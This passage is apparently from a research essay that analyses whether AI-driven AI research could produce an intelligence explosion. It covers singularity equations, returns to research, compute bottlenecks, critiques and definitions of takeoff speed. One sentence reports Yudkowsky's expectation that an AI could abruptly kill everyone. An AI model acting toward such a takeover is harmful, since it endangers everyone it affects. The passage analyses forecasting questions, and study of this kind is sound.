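Moravec had tried something similar in a set of notes, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999). In his first model, each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people produce the knowledge at a steady pace, computers improve exponentially. If computers produce it, there is a singularity. Moravec thought this too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He weakened the assumption until computing power was only proportional to knowledge, which gave exponential growth.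 But when he supposed that the number of computers also grew in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grew as the square of knowledge, and the two feedbacks together produced a singularity that neither would have caused alone.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In all these models, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity on some date. Ord shows that this is because the models make dA/dt a power of A. Suppose dA/dt is some other function, f(A). Gaining a small amount dA then takes time dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the time it takes to reach infinity, which is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. There is a singularity if this integral is finite, but not if it is infinite, however steep the curve becomes.

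His main example is f(A) = A × log A. The growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit, so A grows faster than any exponential, but it is still finite at every date. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, the first three doublings take about eight, five and three and a half months, and the nth takes about 1/n of a year. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows very slowly but has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. A passes 2^1,000 after about seven years and 2^1,000,000 after about fourteen.

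Growth is super-exponential if its relative growth rate rises without limit, and singular if it reaches infinity in finite time. All singular growth of this kind is super-exponential, but some super-exponential growth remains finite at every finite time. In these continuous models, a small change to the equation can determine whether there is a singularity. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to restore it.

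The formula A × log A could arise naturally if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Ord reports that Kurzweil favoured the same formula for much the same reason, and thought long-run data already showed the double exponential growth it implies. Although people associate Kurzweil with the singularity more than almost anyone else, he doubted there would be a mathematical one. He found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

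A rising growth rate does not necessarily lead to a singularity. Ord imagines that some measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. This is acceleration in the strict sense, and if r were fixed above 1, it would have to end in a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and remains finite at every t.

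Another measure has a monthly growth rate, read at the start of each month, of 10%, then 12%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 60%. These rates are 60% divided by 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so at the start of the seventh month the divisor reaches zero and the rate becomes infinite. For the first few months, this series looks much less dramatic than the first.

### Feedback arrives in rounds

The equations so far assume that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help to build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

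A singularity is impossible if the feedback arrives in rounds of fixed length. Suppose r = 2, k = 1 a year and A starts at 1. In the continuous model, A is infinite after one year. If the feedback arrives once a year instead, each round adds the square of the current level, and A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. Each round adds a finite amount, and only finitely many rounds fit into any number of years, so A never becomes infinite.

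In this example, the doubling time falls from twelve months in the first round to about one month in the fifth and keeps falling towards zero. This shows that growth is super-exponential, but a singularity also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough.

Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's argument. Suppose AI systems do all the work of improving computer chips, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

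Now suppose that nobody can design and manufacture a new generation of chips in less than six months. The first three doublings still take 3.5 years, but from then on speed doubles every six months, which is steady exponential growth. After ten years, speed has doubled 16 times and is about 65,000 times its starting level. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, it would have risen 32-fold. A minimum generation time removes the singularity, but growth can still be extremely fast.

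Shrinking towards zero is not enough by itself. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many have happened. Ord's theorem is that growth in rounds produces a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps in a finite time.
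- The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

The second condition is easy to meet. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough, and so are gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first condition must hold however large the gains are. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly less, the rounds take about 101 years in total, and A reaches infinity by then even with the shrinking gains above.

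In continuous models, super-exponential growth without a singularity needs an unusual formula such as A × log A. When feedback arrives in rounds, Ord considers this kind of growth the default, because AI systems may well improve by more each round, but the rounds are unlikely to become arbitrarily short. His argument seems strongest for chips and large training runs, which require physical work that takes time, and weaker for small software changes, which can take seconds.

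### When infinity is harmless

A measure can become infinite without the thing it measures becoming infinite. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its tasks wrong and the error rate falls by two percentage points a year, from 10% to 8%, 6%, 4%, 2% and then zero. Over the same years, the average number of tasks per error rises from 10 to 12.5, 17, 25, 50 and then infinity. The second series has a singularity after five years, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of this kind.

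Ord uses the mean time between failures to make this point, and warns that time horizons behave similarly. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on one fairly narrow range of tasks, and the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity. He borrows from physics the distinction between infinities that depend on the choice of coordinates and those that don't. The first mathematical description of a black hole had an infinity at its edge, which physicists took decades to show was an artefact of the coordinates. The infinity at the centre remained whichever coordinates they used.

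A good check is therefore to look for a second reasonable measure that stays finite. A percentage that stops at 100 is one. A broader test might be another, since unlimited computing efficiency, for example, might not make a system good at work that has no clear way to be scored. Taking the logarithm of the original measure doesn't help, because if A goes to infinity, log A does too, on the same date. In this respect, the claim that there is a singularity depends less on the choice of scale than the claim that progress is accelerating.

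### From human speed to machine speed

Ord isn't sure that anyone who works on these models expects a real infinity. They treat the singularity as a sign that something missing from the equations must take over before the blow-up date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defends such models in the usual way, arguing that they can describe growth accurately for a limited period even if they fail outside it. Exponential models of animal populations are also useful for a limited period, although no population doubles for ever.

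Ord expects two limits to matter, a minimum generation time and a ceiling on capability. If the first one takes effect well before the second, an intelligence explosion would have four phases:

1. People do nearly all the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI does more and more of it, so generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase in which growth is super-exponential.
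3. Generation times reach their minimum, and capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

The third phase depends on the assumption that each round multiplies capability by a constant factor. Ord finds this plausible, but if each round instead added a constant amount, capability would rise in a straight line.

The slowest steps that nobody can skip set the minimum generation time. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that organises its work, in seconds. Improving the way developers train a large model takes months, and replacing the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Fast loops such as rewriting the scaffold change only a small part of the process, so they would probably run out of improvements quickly if everything else stayed the same.

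The ceiling could also be much lower than people often assume. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion sets no upper limit. Progress might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or at what can be learned from the available training data, so two intelligence explosions could end at different levels. The plateau might still be far above human ability, but the equations don't determine where it lies.

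Progress could still be fast and dangerous without a mathematical singularity. Ord points out that even after a single jump to ten times the human pace, the world would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

### Why early measurements cannot settle it

Noise is one obstacle to predicting what will happen from a measurement of r today. In the table above, r = 1 and r = 1.1 give 2.00 and 2.05 after one year, a difference of about 2.5%, and 4.0 and 4.4 after two. Only the second ever reaches infinity, after 14.4 years. The error ranges on METR's time horizons are many times wider than 2.5%, so a forecaster with measurements of that quality could not tell the two apart.

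Even with better data, we could observe only a finite stretch of f(A), but whether a process blows up depends on f(A) all the way to infinity. Feedback can weaken or strengthen at higher levels of capability, and for population it weakened after thousands of years. Ord concludes that measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without a strong assumption about the formula. He would still count a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as some evidence against it.

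He also proposes that AI companies report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Generation times are easier to define than intelligence, and they bear directly on the Zeno condition. A singularity is impossible for as long as the rounds aren't getting shorter, regardless of capability scores.

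## How to judge whether AI-driven AI research would keep accelerating

AI companies now use AI for much of the work of building better AI. People call this recursive self-improvement. Ord deliberately applies the term to everything from AI that helps researchers a little to a full intelligence explosion, including cases where AI makes progress a few times faster and cases where the gains soon run out. Three situations are worth separating because each requires different evidence.

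| Situation | What someone would have to observe |
|---|---|
| AI helps researchers | Researchers do comparable work faster or better with AI than without it |
| AI multiplies the speed of research | Progress settles at a faster pace that extra staff and computing power can't explain |
| AI research sustains its own acceleration | The growth rate keeps rising as AI improves, even with no more staff or computing power |

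Suppose AI software becomes twice as efficient every twelve months. If AI makes coding ten times faster but coding is only a fifth of the work, projects take 82% as long as before, and the doubling time falls to about ten months. If AI makes all the work three times as fast, the doubling time falls to four months and stays there. If AI research sustains its own acceleration, the doubling time might fall to ten months, then eight, then six, and keep falling with the same staff and chips.

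Leading AI companies keep adding staff and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Progress could therefore speed up for a while even without any feedback from AI into AI research. To find out whether that feedback could sustain itself, researchers have to estimate its strength with a model.

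Researchers also use "intelligence explosion" in different senses. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the term for acceleration that sustains itself with fixed computing power and human labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A one-off jump to twelve times the present speed would fit a year's progress into a month, so it could meet Chan and colleagues' definition without meeting either of the others.

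### Does each doubling pay for the next?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that AI can do all AI research and that the supply of chips is fixed, then ask whether better software alone could make progress accelerate. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements come first, so each further one takes more research. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger.

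The key quantity is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which economists call the returns to research. If the returns are above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough extra AI labour to pay for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If they equal 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if they are below 1, it slows down. (In the notation of the previous section the returns are λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when the exponent r is, although the two numbers usually differ.)

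Tadepalli lists several published estimates, including those below. The last column is calculated from the central estimates, assuming that AI does all the research and that researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

| Field | Returns to research | Range | Each doubling takes, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% less time |
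| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% less time |

The figures for vision and language models come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, so the feedback would overcome diminishing returns. In that case, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months. But Eth and Davidson use the number of human researchers to approximate research effort. If some of the past improvement came from growing computing power for experiments, the returns to labour alone would be lower than they estimate.

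### Why capability and efficiency can't replace each other

A model that measures research only by the amount of labour implies that enough mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one, whether they are people or copies of an AI. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

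Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. An explosion in his model requires both to improve fast enough.

Suppose efficiency improves but capability doesn't. AI then does its own tasks ever more cheaply, while the tasks that only people can do hold everything up. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed

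L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the output of the human researchers alone, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, a share of 50% caps research at about six times what people could do alone. A share of 90% raises the cap to about 370 times, but there is still a cap.

If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, AI learns new tasks, but the chips still supply only a fixed amount of labour, which has to cover more tasks. Efficiency gains would increase that supply, as population growth increases the supply of human labour. Without them, a company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for the equivalent of 9,000 more can never exceed the research output of 10,000, even if AI learns to do nearly everything.

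In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the share that only humans can do shrinks fast enough, so an explosion doesn't require full automation of AI research. Full automation wouldn't guarantee an explosion either, because diminishing returns or bottlenecks could still prevent one, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Good, by contrast, thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

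### Tadepalli's estimates

For the efficiency estimate, Tadepalli uses doubling rates of about 1.33 a year for software efficiency and about 1.24 a year for research staff. Dividing the first by the second gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability indirectly from METR's time horizons:

1. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 2.8 times a year. He attributes 46% of that growth to software, which leaves about 1.3 doublings.
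2. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The human-only share then halves about 1.7 times a year.
3. Because tasks depend on one another, each halving of that share raises the cap on research about sixfold. The cap therefore doubles about 4.3 times a year.
4. Dividing by the growth in research staff gives roughly 3.5. Tadepalli reports 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

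Both central estimates are above 1, but both intervals include values below 1. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Capability alone was fast enough in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns that the 49% is a share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

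The more robust result is that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the bottleneck. Its returns were lower in 80% of the draws. The central estimate of those returns is also very close to the threshold of 1, and would have been 1 if research staff had grown about 2.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, with the same progress.

Better measurements of efficiency would therefore help most. One of Tadepalli's sources implies that the computing power needed for a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, implies gains of about 9% a year. No explosion happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all the other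 inputs together.

The capability estimate may be less reliable than it looks. It depends on how much of research work consists of very long tasks, which Tadepalli infers from 96 tasks that METR timed people on. METR timed people on few of its longest tasks, so there is little data on the tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also designed its tasks to test AI, so their lengths may differ from those of researchers' everyday work.

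Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and it treats better-than-human research judgement only as an efficiency gain. Such judgement is prominent in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

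Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback loop in current AI research, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the strengths of these three links shows whether an improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement larger than the first.

To link research effort to algorithms, they assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so the returns are 1, meaning that doubling research inputs doubles efficiency. To link algorithms to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which works out to an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7,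 so under these assumptions Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

They have almost no direct evidence about that last link, so they make a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching that threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

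Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from the staff's impressions. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that efficiency triples each year. Another cited estimate is that it grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same research inputs, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% figure. If the real productivity gain was only twofold, the 9% figure would drop to about 4% per point, below both thresholds.

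The average since 2025 may also hide a recent change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average would be 9% per point, but the latest models would be adding about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow in this way, as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

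One period above the threshold also wouldn't guarantee that acceleration continues. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They consider such spurts likely because they expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, particularly those where it can easily check the results.

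### What the companies report

The evidence from AI companies is mostly about whether AI helps their researchers, and it strongly suggests that it does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more code doesn't necessarily mean better algorithms, so these figures don't show how much faster AI is improving.

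Anthropic's index of research automation is more useful. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Chan and colleagues report that Claude "led" 1% of this work in March 2026 and 26% in August, where "led" means that Claude did the work itself with only broad human supervision.

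The index allows a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. If all work that Claude doesn't lead counts as human-only, the human-only share fell from 99% to 74% in five months. With this rate and his other assumptions, his formula gives capability returns of slightly under 1 instead of 3.45. The comparison is crude, because AI also does much of the work it doesn't lead, and five months is a short period. Still, it suggests that the capability condition is less certain to hold than METR's horizons imply.

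Anthropic also says it has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it can attribute to AI. METR's November report found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising nearly twice as fast as before, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement. More chips or staff can also make scores rise faster, so the speed-up alone doesn't show how much AI contributed.

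OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. This is a claim about capability, and the system as described is a helper. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers could complete in hours or days. OpenAI has also reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. That suggests the company finds AI coding valuable, but it also means research inputs are growing faster, so unless progress has sped up to match, the returns to research have fallen.

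Naam is more sceptical of the trend and argues that horizons are growing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. If he is right, Tadepalli's estimate of capability is too high, because it relies on benchmarks. But if Tadepalli's other central estimates hold, the horizon's doubling time would have to lengthen from 131 days to about 450 before capability grew too slowly to keep research accelerating.

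The companies' figures are self-reported, and we can't use an index of staff time, a list of completed tasks and a share of computing power to tell which company has the stronger feedback, because they measure different things. None of them measures research progress with staff and computing power held fixed, and we would need that measurement to support a claim of self-sustaining acceleration.

### The September 2026 paper

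Chan and 21 co-authors argue that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could trigger an intelligence explosion. They agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

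Their argument starts from an estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. They add that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers, so having many more could speed it up substantially. The second claim is weaker than the first. A kitchen with one oven is much slower with one cook than with ten, but a hundred cooks would not make it ten times faster still.

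Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for diminishing returns. They calculate that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation if returns stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared. From the same starting pace, a tenfold speed-up takes nearly three times as long with returns of 1.2 as with returns of 1.9.

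The paper gives the estimates little independent support, because Eth and Davidson both co-wrote it and its argument about diminishing returns uses the same kind of model as their 2025 report. Its broad author list shows that researchers inside and outside the companies take the possibility seriously, but the paper adds no new measurement of the returns.

Chan and colleagues identify other obstacles. Human-written internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. AI can generate its own training material where it can check the results quickly, as in mathematics and coding, but checking results in biology may require slow experiments. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which ones. Large training runs can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one improvement in AI can contribute to the next.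 Developers can avoid part of that delay by improving an existing model after its main training.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers, human or artificial, need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, with most of the rest going to experiments. If AI adds a million researchers but the supply of chips doesn't grow, those researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

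The effect on the returns could be large. Suppose computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third. Doubling the labour without adding computing power then raises output by only 26%, and the returns fall to a third of their previous value. For language models, they fall from 1.89 to 0.63, so progress slows down. An automatically generated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* on the Effective Altruism Forum uses about the same weights and also puts the returns below 1.

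Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient in the past, so the same chips could run more experiments each year. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already predict some larger-scale results from very small experiments.

Whether the reply works depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Whitfill and Wu studied this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows yet whether experiments have to grow that much.

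The gains from better algorithms may also depend on growing computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that the researchers accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. If future improvements also need ever larger training runs to be effective, they will achieve much less once the supply of chips stops growing.

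Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected more computing power each year. If the supply were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at the scale they have. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that many such algorithms exist. The need for computing power seems the most serious weakness in the case for a software-driven explosion, since it could reverse the result even if the estimates of past returns are right.

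### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues against a stronger claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence. He disputes the assumption that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to far surpass ours.

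He compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are warier and live deeper. The difficulty comes from the pond, so a better angler would face it too. He argues that AI researchers would likewise face diminishing returns, even if they remembered more and learned faster than people. His examples include computer chips, where research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

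Models such as Eth and Davidson's already include diminishing returns, so the dispute is about their size. Thorstad's chip example shows that diminishing returns can be quite mild by this measure. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the period. Keeping up that pace with an 18-fold fall in productivity takes about 18 times the effort, or a little over four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. The example shows that falling research productivity can't by itself rule out an explosion. It doesn't show that chips could have improved themselves explosively, since twice as many transistors don't do twice as much research.

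Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks would limit acceleration. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up enormously and the rest doesn't, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Tadepalli's capability condition deals with the same problem by requiring the slow part to keep shrinking. Thorstad further argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Elo ratings are logarithmic.

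Thorstad's objection to extrapolation is harder to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that small differences in the ability to design machines can produce large differences in the machines, and cited Alan Turing's early work on computers. Thorstad replies that one moment in the history of computing, before the easy discoveries were gone, can't show that the same relationship will hold through many rounds of self-improvement. The estimates of the returns have a similar weakness, because they come from a limited period when people did most of the research and computing power was growing fast. Tadepalli also assumes that the strength of the feedback stays constant as the technology advances.

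Diminishing returns matter more the longer the acceleration has to last. Thorstad accepts that they may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Making AI progress ten times as fast within eighteen months may need far less sustained growth than building machines that surpass humans by as much as humans surpass mice. Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger against the singularity hypothesis than against the more limited explosion that Chan and colleagues describe.

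### Measurements that would help

The most direct test would measure separately how research output responds to labour and to computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much of each they give research teams. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

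If doubling the number of researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both researchers and chips, a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop the feedback soon. If it would achieve very little, millions of AI researchers might add much less than we would expect from their number. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how quickly the cost of a fixed level of performance is falling. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. both want the spending figures, and Tadepalli considers the rate of efficiency progress the most valuable thing to measure.

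## How to tell a sudden transition from a gradual one

Suppose AI research does begin to sustain its own acceleration. People could still disagree about whether the change was sudden, because they use the word in different ways. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and someone who calls it "fast" or "hard" may be answering any of four questions:

1. How long does it last, from a stated start to a stated end?
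2. Does it break from the earlier trend or continue it, however steeply?
3. Does one project go through it alone, or do many take part?
4. Could people have foreseen the outcome?

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A government laboratory might secretly improve its AI at a steady pace for twenty years, which would be a long takeoff, on trend, with one participant. If ten companies went from human-level AI to superintelligence in the same month, on a curve they had all extrapolated correctly, the takeoff would be short but would also be on trend, foreseen and involve several participants.

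A break from the trend can be foreseeable too. Planes were the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic until 1957, and the first intercontinental missile was about 500 years ahead of the trend in delivery speed. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that anyone who had watched rockets improve faster than planes could plausibly have predicted the jump.

Debates about takeoff often combine several of these questions. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) contrasts a "fast takeoff", in which a small group makes a breakthrough, with a continuous acceleration shared by many. AISafety.info separates speed from continuity and notes that Christiano's "slow" takeoff leads to hyperbolic growth, so it could be smooth and still become extremely fast.

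### Definitions by duration

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. In Daniel Kokotajlo's summary, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson starts measuring earlier, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year if they prioritised doing so. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI needed for the work.

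Davidson's estimate uses "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that the 100% system needs about 10,000 times as much as the 20% system, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If effective compute grew about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. In his full model, AI speeds up research and economic growth during the transition, which cuts the time to about five years. When he ran the model with many combinations of plausible inputs, the median was about three years, with 80% of results between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

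He expects the further step to superintelligence to take less than a year. His forecast is therefore a takeoff of about three years by his definition but less than one year by Bostrom's, so a duration means little unless the forecaster states the start and end points.

Because the model assumes that AI improves continuously with research effort, it can estimate how long a continuous takeoff would last but cannot show that the takeoff would be continuous. It also ignores delays in putting AI to use. To allow for these limitations, Davidson keeps the three-year median in his personal estimate but widens the 80% range to between about four months and 20 years.

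### Christiano's test on two series

The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds* distinguish how quickly AI improves from how quickly its impact grows. Christiano's test measures impact, and counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a takeoff he counts as slow would be dramatic, since output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

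Here are two invented series for world output.

| Year | Series A | Growth in A | Series B | Growth in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 103 | 3% | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 109 | 6% | 106 | 3% |
| 3 | 122 | 12% | 109 | 3% |
| 4 | 144 | 18% | 113 | 3% |
| 5 | 180 | 25% | 116 | 3% |
| 6 | 243 | 35% | 119 | 3% |
| 7 | 390 | 60% | 123 | 3% |
| 8 | 779 | 100% | 779 | 533% |

In series A, output more than doubles between year 2 and year 6. The first one-year doubling comes later, between years 7 and 8, so this is a slow takeoff. In series B, output grows by 23% in seven years and then more than sixfold in the next year, so this is a fast takeoff. The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise series B would count as slow, because its output also doubles between years 4 and 8.

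A takeoff that counts as slow could still take most people by surprise. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose people produce 100 units, growing by 3% a year, and AI produces 1.4, tripling every year. Over five years, total output goes from 101 to 107, 119, 147, 226 and 456. The takeoff is slow because output more than doubles over the first four years before it first doubles in a single year, the fifth. But AI's share of output rises from about a tenth after two years to about three-quarters after five. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, total output would have risen by only about a quarter in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast.

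Kokotajlo applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of past world output and found two apparent fast takeoffs. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier period of 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. The data for such early dates are sparse, but if they are right, a fast takeoff now would be the first in about 5,000 years. The two early cases also show that a takeoff can be fast relative to earlier growth and still last for millennia.

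The test also depends on AI's effects appearing in economic output. In a written exchange with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky said he expected output to stay near its usual trend until an AI abruptly killed everyone, because regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from transforming the economy first. If he is right, there would be no four-year doubling to serve as a warning. Someone who wants an early warning would have to watch AI capabilities as well as output.

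### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began the best-known argument over takeoff on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and later exchanges. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which he called "foom". Hanson expected AI to improve through the work of many firms that trade with and copy one another.

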